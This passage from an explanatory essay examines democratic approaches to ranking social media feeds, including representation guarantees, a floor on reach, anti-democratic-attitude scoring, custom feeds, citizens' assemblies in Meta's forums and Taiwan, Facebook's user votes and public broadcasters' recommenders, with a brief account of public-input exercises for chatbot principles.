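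Suppose 100 parents will see ten comments chosen from a larger set. Sixty like the same ten comments, and the other forty like a different ten. Ranking by the number of approvals fills all ten places with the majority's favourites, so the other forty parents see nothing they like. Under justified representation, any ten parents who like the same comment are a large enough group to require representation, so the selection must include at least one comment that the forty like.

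The forty people in the minority may get only one comment, because the condition is met once they all approve of a single displayed comment. The majority can then keep the other nine places. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) discuss a stricter version in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. It requires each displayed comment to represent about the same number of people, which would give the minority four places.

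Revel and colleagues tested the basic condition on comments about campus protests from Remesh, an online consultation service. They used ten questions from two sessions of about 300 Americans each and selected eight comments per question. They ranked comments by the number of approvals (their measure of engagement), by approval across three political groups, and by Jigsaw's scores for qualities such as curiosity and respect.

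| Ranked by | People who approved of nothing shown, without the guarantee | With the guarantee | Loss in the ranking's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
| Jigsaw's scores | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

The guarantee therefore reduced engagement only slightly, and bridging alone had left out almost as many people as engagement ranking. The 15 per cent loss was avoidable, because the comments chosen by Jigsaw's scores already met the condition on every question, but the researchers' shortcut algorithm replaced some of them anyway.

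The losses could be larger in other settings. Revel and colleagues prove that, with ten comments on display, the guarantee can remove nine-tenths of the diverse-approval score in the worst case. If users fall into two camps, each with a comment that all its members like, the loss is at most a fifth. The test also re-ranked old comments, and Remesh had predicted most of the votes from a small number of real ones. The test does not show whether people would click less or spend less time on a live site.

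Whether the guarantee covers the reformers depends on the number of places. At 12 per cent, they fall just short of the 12.5 per cent needed when a platform shows eight comments, but exceed the 10 per cent needed when it shows ten. Even then, the condition can be met without showing their comment. If five of every twelve supporters also approve of "slow down", which is on display, only 7 per cent are left with nothing they like, which is too few to guarantee a place. A movement whose members share many ordinary opinions with their neighbours could therefore count as represented even if its distinctive proposal is not shown.

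Hafid and colleagues warn that even the stricter version can leave out a new and very unpopular opinion. They also tested a diversity rule, which picks comments so that every opinion is close enough to at least one comment on display. This rule is better suited to finding a reformer with little support, but it can't distinguish reformers from cranks.

### A minimum audience for everyone

Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, starts with speakers, drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that citizens are not equals if some have far more opportunity than others to influence political decisions, even when each has one vote. Being heard is a way to influence decisions, so on this view democracy requires a fair distribution of reach as well as votes. Brown cites research finding that the top 1 per cent of Twitter users got far more attention than everyone else combined.

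Ideally, two people with equal ambition and equal ability to interest an audience would have the same chance of finding one. No platform can measure whether they do, because nobody knows whether people would have liked a post they never saw. Brown therefore proposes a principle of charity: platforms should not assume that obscure speakers deserve their obscurity, since money, free time and past popularity all affect reach.

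The practical proposal is a "recommendation floor". Each verified person might receive 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week. The limit on posts would discourage flooding, and the platform would send them to people with a relevant location or interest. Brown considers three objections:

- **Property.** Owners may say they can exclude whomever they like. Brown replies that this right weakens when a private space serves a public function, just as a café owner cannot turn people away because of their race.
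- **Listeners' freedom.** Users would see more posts they did not want. Brown answers that they could still scroll past or block them, and that present recommendations rest on guesses about what people like more than on choices they made.
- **Money.** Platforms and influencers might earn less. Brown argues that democratic goals can justify limits on business, as public health justifies warning labels on cigarettes.

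The reply about listeners depends on how many people use the floor. If 5 per cent of users each posted ten political posts a week, the average user would have to see about 36 guaranteed posts a day. Participants in the X trial by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, so guaranteed posts would fill almost a quarter of such a feed. If 25 per cent of users posted that often, the average user would have to see 179 guaranteed posts a day, more than those participants saw in total. Views that a post would get anyway would count towards its floor, but if the policy got many people to speak, the platform would still have to set the floor far lower.

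Of all these rules, a floor on reach helps unpopular views most, because a speaker gets it whether or not anyone approves. One parent's case for closing the road could reach up to 5,000 viewers a week. Sending posts to people with a relevant interest might waste some of that reach on cyclists who already agree. The floor would also cover only posts that pass moderation, so a filter that misclassifies someone's dialect could still silence them. Lawful bad ideas would get the same help as good ones, because the platform would not be asked to tell them apart.

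Brown also discusses a cap on view counts but doesn't defend it. A cap would stop famous accounts from drowning out others, but it could also stop a video of police brutality from spreading, and reform movements often depend on such moments.

### Scoring posts for their effect on democracy

A societal objective function scores posts on something social scientists already know how to measure. Jia and colleagues, for example, added up each post's ratings on eight anti-democratic attitudes to decide whether to move it down.

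The first test used human ratings of posts and involved 1,380 American partisans. Compared with an engagement-based feed, moving high-scoring posts down reduced hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Neither change made people feel that the feed threatened free speech. Moving posts down had the same effect in a test of 558 people that used GPT-4's ratings instead.

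These feeds were prepared, whereas participants in the later trial by Piccardi and colleagues used their own X feeds. Those shown hostile posts lower in their feeds felt slightly warmer towards the other party. The extension moved an average of 85 posts a day for each of them, but their likes, reposts and use of X did not change significantly. Jia told Northeastern University that the team "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship.

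The measure is less neutral than it sounds because it can penalise reformers. Its eight attitudes include support for political violence, but also opposition to cooperation between parties, social distrust and unwillingness to associate with opponents. A polite post about closing the road would express none of these. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison rejected any compromise with slaveholders and publicly burned a copy of the US Constitution in 1854. He could plausibly have expressed four of the eight attitudes, enough for Piccardi and colleagues to move a post down, while a courteous defence of slavery might have expressed none.

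Removing the attitudes that also flag reformers' posts would make the ranking rule less effective. In an exploratory analysis by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw a higher proportion of posts opposing cooperation between parties tended to feel colder towards the other side. A platform could exempt causes it considers just, but its staff would then have to decide which causes qualify.

### Letting users choose

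Letting users choose how posts are ranked avoids imposing one rule on everybody. One way to offer that choice is "middleware", software from an outside provider that ranks or filters posts on someone else's platform. Bluesky's custom feeds work this way. According to *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of posts about academic research, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's own server whenever she opens the feed, and the server returns a ranked list of posts. Users can pin several feeds and swipe between them.

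Some tools let users choose how their feeds are ranked even when the platform doesn't offer that choice. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that re-ranks X feeds according to values users pick from a library. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that users could tell which values a feed favoured and reconfigure their own feeds to match the values they wanted. With such a tool, someone tired of quarrels could have them ranked lower without waiting for X to infer that preference from her clicks.

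The usual worry is that few people will bother to choose a feed. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) counted 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky, of which 49,069 had at least one subscriber. Half of those had three subscribers or fewer, 77 per cent had ten or fewer, and the largest had 50,757. Many tiny feeds are unsurprising when anyone can make one, and these figures don't measure how much of people's reading happens outside the default feed. A simple, visible choice can attract more users. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 X experiment had already chosen the chronological tab.

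A custom feed would help the reformers find each other, and learning that forty other families want the road closed might give a hesitant parent the courage to speak at a meeting. It would do little to reach opponents, who have no reason to subscribe. The mother might choose a feed that favours safety and see even more warnings about children walking alone. Neighbours with different feeds could also form different ideas of what the town accepts, each believing their own feed is the fair one. People who never open the settings will see the default feed, so somebody still has to decide which rule it should follow.

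## Public input into what feeds should promote

The public, rather than a company or a regulator, could choose the rule for the default feed. The technologist Aviv Ovadya, who co-wrote *Bridging Systems*, calls this "platform democracy", according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. The table lists its main forms, from least to most public power.

| Form | Who takes part | Their task | How answers reach the ranking | Who can refuse |
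|---|---|---|---|---|
| User survey | A sample of users, ideally random | Rate posts or programmes | A model predicts ratings for new items, which become part of each item's score | The platform, for instance by giving the ratings little weight |
| Advisory panel | Experts or representatives of groups | Comment on plans | Staff revise the plans | The platform |
| Citizens' assembly | A sample that resembles the population | Weigh options after a balanced briefing | Staff turn recommendations into a measurable target | The platform or government, though it may owe a public reply |
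| Binding vote | Any user who wants to vote | Choose between written options | The company adopts the winner | Nobody, if turnout is high enough |

### Surveys and advisory panels

Survey ratings are the easiest answers to turn into a ranking rule because they are already numbers. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes how the Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched. NPO turns the answers into a score, which reflects only the views of people who watched the programme, and uses it as a weight in its recommender.

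Meese and Herbertson plan to collect everything the site News.com.au publishes in a month, have a nationally representative panel of Australians rate a random sample of the articles for personal and public interest, and train a model to predict ratings for the rest. The model would rely largely on features of the headlines, including how famous the people in them are and how surprising the wording is. Headlines are weak evidence of public value, since a prime minister's name can appear above a report on a new law or a piece about her holiday. Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the plan.

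Advisory panels usually consist of people with a professional interest in the subject. For *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), the researchers consulted about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a network of companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups. The members rated a list of values and discussed them in a workshop, and the researchers then revised the list. The revised list could not determine what a platform should do when two values conflict, as free expression and safety often do.

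### What citizens' assemblies recommended

In early 2022, Meta convened three online assemblies with a total of 257 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Participants discussed posts about climate change that may mislead people but contain no claim that fact-checkers could disprove. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran the assemblies with Meta, gave participants four options: inform users, for example with a label; reduce the posts' spread, for example by ranking them lower; ban the posts; or do nothing.

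All three assemblies preferred informing users. Participants generally opposed ranking the posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion of climate change. However, the organisers had not told them how well each option was likely to work, so some may have chosen labels because they believed labels were effective.

Meta at first refused to tell Platformer what the assemblies had decided. It later told the Behavioural Insights Team that it had used lessons from them in several existing projects, including a tool for adding trusted climate information to comments. It is hard to tell what Meta would have done differently without the assemblies.

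That December, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a much larger forum on bullying in virtual reality. Meta counts 6,488 participants from 32 countries. They discussed 56 proposals over a weekend, questioned experts who disagreed with each other, and answered the same questionnaire before and after. The table shows support for some of the proposals about members-only spaces, according to the lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*.

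| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give platforms access to video from members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying is repeated, make the creator take a moderation course | 67% | 78% |
| Where bullying is repeated, make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Where bullying is repeated, remove the space | 39% | 43% |
| Where bullying is repeated, ban the creator from making more spaces | 38% | 45% |

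Most participants here supported making a space less visible, which is similar to ranking a post lower. People may accept reduced reach for repeated bullying but not for a misleading opinion.

Meta says this forum played a direct role in one product change, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta's later forums have all been about AI, each smaller than the last, with 1,545 people in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025.

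### Taiwan's online deliberations

Taiwan has used online deliberation to make laws. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) describes vTaiwan, a platform that volunteers built in 2015. It uses software called Polis, which lets people post short comments and vote on other people's, but not reply to them. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows everyone a map of the groups, which encourages them to write comments that both sides will support.

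In a debate about the taxi company Uber, the Polis software found one group in favour of the company and another, about twice as large, against it. Participants eventually produced seven statements that almost all of them approved, such as a call to register private passenger vehicles, and the government adopted rules along those lines. *Sorting a Public?* argues that the participants' comments were more nuanced than the two camps suggested, which would mean that the software exaggerated the divide that the debate later appeared to close.

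By August 2018, vTaiwan had listed 26 cases on its website and said that 80 per cent of them had led to "decisive government action". But the government could ignore the results, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". About 450 people had helped agree rules for selling alcohol online, but a new administration withdrew the resulting bill along with all others awaiting approval.

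In March 2024, Taiwan's government held an assembly on how large platforms should use AI to keep information reliable. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, received 1,760 valid replies and brought 447 people together online for an afternoon. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* that organisers matched participants to the population by age, gender and region. Even so, about 88 per cent of participants had a college education. The organisers wanted about half to be people who needed a computer or the internet at work, but the actual share was 93 per cent.

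Participants' support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use for content and data analysis fell from 83.1 to 55.6 per cent after they discussed it, by far the largest change on any proposal. A platform that relied on a quick survey would have found much more support for disclosure than one that let people discuss the question first.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says that the assembly's ideas on advertising became law within two months and that deepfake investment scams later fell by more than 94 per cent. The ministry's report says only that participants' views matched an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. The law requires large platforms to verify who their advertisers are, but the report does not list this among the proposals.

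The fall in scams seems large. The ministry detected 38,139 advertisements impersonating someone in the worst week of 2024, and an average of about 670 a week in June 2026. But the ministry had been scanning for them since before the assembly met, so the assembly may have caused little of the fall.

### Facebook's votes

Facebook went furthest in giving users formal power. Between 2009 and 2012 it held three votes on its written policies and promised to follow the result if at least 30 per cent of users took part.

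| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 200 million | About 0.3% | About 75% backed the new policies, and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | Not binding, and Facebook did not follow it |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | Under 0.07% | 88% wanted to keep the existing policies, and Facebook changed them |

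Facebook's last user vote was partly about whether to keep voting. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) explains that the new policies took away users' power to approve or reject changes. To stop this, about 300 million people would have had to take part, nearly 450 times as many as did. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) wrote for Facebook that the company had made "substantial efforts" to encourage voting, through emails and people's news feeds. After the first vote, ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* had reported that Facebook would lower the turnout threshold, but more than three years later it was still 30 per cent.

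These votes are weak evidence that users do not care how feeds work, because they were about long legal documents, not ranking. They do show that on very large platforms, a high turnout threshold makes it almost impossible for users to win, while a low one lets a small, organised group decide for everyone.

A random sample avoids both problems if most of the people invited take part. A random sample of 2,000 people could measure opinion to within about 2 percentage points, whereas 668,872 volunteers may differ from other users by an unknown amount. In practice, few people accept such invitations, as happened with the Taiwanese assembly.

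### Goals set by a public mission

The public can also act through elected governments, which set the missions of public broadcasters. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) notes that these broadcasters have a legal duty to serve values such as universality and diversity.

In *Public service algorithms*, Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025) compare the BBC with VRT, the public broadcaster in Dutch-speaking Belgium. VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens people's tastes. VRT measures this with a "taste score", which rises as someone's viewing spreads across a fixed set of categories, mostly genres. The media regulator reviews the results. The BBC has made similar promises about breadth and impartiality, but no outside rule covers its algorithms, so it can revise those promises itself.

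The regulator found that between September and December 2022 the taste score doubled among VRT users who had started with a low one. The recommender probably didn't cause all of that rise, because unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average over time. Editors' choices of what to feature also contributed. And a viewer of crime dramas can raise her score by adding cookery and football, without hearing any opinions she disagrees with.

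A VRT researcher told Iordache and colleagues that the duty to broaden tastes makes it "much more difficult to get a strongly performing algorithm". But the two goals do not always conflict. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) report that when the German broadcaster ARD compared methods on its live video service, one simple technique did best on both engagement and public value.

Few broadcasters have managed to build diversity into a recommender as a value in its own right. *Diversity of What?* (2024) attributes this partly to the gap between journalists' values and the measures engineers use.

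### From a panel's wish to a ranking rule

If a citizens' assembly asks a platform to show people disagreement without contempt, someone first has to define both terms. A post might count as disagreement if it argues against the reader's view on a contested question, and as contempt if it treats people on the other side as stupid or worthless rather than just mistaken.

A sample of users then rates several thousand posts, and a model learns to predict two numbers for each new post. One, d, is the chance that the post disagrees with this reader. The other, c, is the chance that people will find it contemptuous. The platform can add a bonus for disagreement that shrinks as contempt rises:

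final score = engagement score + w × d × (1 − c)

Post B, the attack on negligent parents from the first section, had an engagement score of 0.26 with the invented weights. Post C, which calmly argues for sending an adult with young children and mentions two accidents at the crossing, has a score of 0.14. For the mother, d is 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C, while c is 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C.

If w is 0.1, B still ranks above C, 0.278 to 0.212. The platform could truthfully say it had adopted the assembly's recommendation, and the mother would still see the attack first. C overtakes B only when w is above about 0.22, so whoever sets w decides whether the recommendation has any effect.

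The result also depends on who rates the posts. The figure of 0.8 for contempt in B came from the parents it attacks, and parents who agree with B might put it at 0.4. With w at 0.3, the scores are:

| Who judges contempt | Contempt in B | Final score of B | Final score of C | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents whom B attacks | 0.8 | 0.314 | 0.356 | C |
| Parents who agree with B | 0.4 | 0.422 | 0.356 | B |
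| Both groups, averaged | 0.6 | 0.368 | 0.356 | B |

The rule also pushes the friendly post about cycling to school below C, because it agrees with the mother and so gets no bonus. An assembly that wanted some disagreement may not have wanted it to outrank everything else. The platform could instead set targets for the whole feed, such as having a third of posts on a contested question disagree with the reader and at most 2 per cent show contempt, but somebody would have to choose those figures. A model trained to detect contempt could also repeat the mistakes of toxicity classifiers, such as marking down the father who wrote "his ass".

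The assembly would keep more control if the engineers showed it sample feeds built from different definitions and weights and asked which came closest to what it had meant. The platform should then test whether users can explain the other side's reasons better than before, because a fall in the contempt score would show only that the feed contains less of what the model classifies as contempt.

Developers of language models have already tried training them on principles from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans use Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers merged similar statements, left out those that lacked support across the different opinion groups, and trained a model on the rest. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The model performed about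 as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its commercial Claude 3 models, released in 2024.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge possible chatbot answers, then compared their judgements with its own rules for its models. It changed some of the rules and decided against other changes.

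These exercises show that engineers can train a system on what the public asks for, but the company still decides how much of that input to use. Feeds pose a harder problem because their ranking rules determine how many people see what somebody else wrote, while a chatbot's principles govern its own writing.

### Whether the public's answers deserve to count

Feeds have helped to form the views of an assembly's members, so relying on their judgments involves the same circularity as relying on clicks. But deliberation can weaken the influence of earlier experience. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, people who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious than those who had. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that such gaps generally narrowed as both groups moved towards each other.

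The shared briefing may have caused some of that movement, which gives the people who write it influence, so opposing sides should both approve it. Assemblies should also include people who don't use the platform, because it can affect them too. Meta's two forums in 2022 drew on social media users, but someone who has never opened X can still have neighbours whose views it has changed.

Majorities may also restrict what others can say. In the Taiwanese assembly, 87 per cent supported suspending users who severely violate standards of "information integrity", and 84 per cent wanted platforms' AI to rely mainly on internationally accredited information. Such rules would disadvantage a reformer whose claims no official body has yet accepted. Meta's assemblies were more restrained. One set opposed ranking misleading posts lower, and the other rejected the harshest penalties for bullying.

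Letting the public set rules about how people argue is safer than letting it decide which conclusions a feed should favour, since a vote to promote mainstream opinions could silence dissenters much as China's state-set values do. Rules about how people argue can burden dissenters too, as the case of the abolitionist Garrison suggests. Meese and Herbertson propose keeping several scores that reflect different groups' priorities, so that the majority's view does not override the others.

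A company that chooses the questions can also leave out those whose answers might trouble it. Meta sets the agenda for its forums, and has asked about climate posts, virtual reality and AI, but not about how much weight its main feed should give to engagement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, raises a similar concern about Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements on which a group might agree. A language model generated the discussion questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive views. Palomo Hernández adds that publicity about a socially useful AI tool may reduce demand for regulation, which would suit Google. None of this proves that either company acted in bad faith.

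Join, the Taiwanese government's petition platform, offers a partial remedy. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point and explain what it accepts or rejects. A social media platform could likewise let users put questions on an assembly's agenda by petition, and could publish its reply to each of the assembly's recommendations. A law or contract would make the platform's commitment to do so more reliable, since Facebook abolished its own voting system even though most who voted objected.

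A global platform also serves many publics. Meta's climate assemblies had 257 participants, or about 51 per country, which gives each country's result a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the sample was random. The later forum had 6,488 participants, or about 200 per country, with a margin of about 7 points. Samples of this size can reveal broad agreement, but they cannot reliably show where countries differ.

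It is also not obvious that a worldwide majority should decide how parents in one town argue about the walk to school. Ranking rules are easier to adapt to local wishes than many other rules, because the system already calculates each person's feed separately. A platform could apply a French assembly's rule to users in France and a Nigerian assembly's rule to users in Nigeria. The same post would then be promoted more in one country than in the other, and its author might not know why. Local control would also give the public little say in a country where the government picks the assembly's members.
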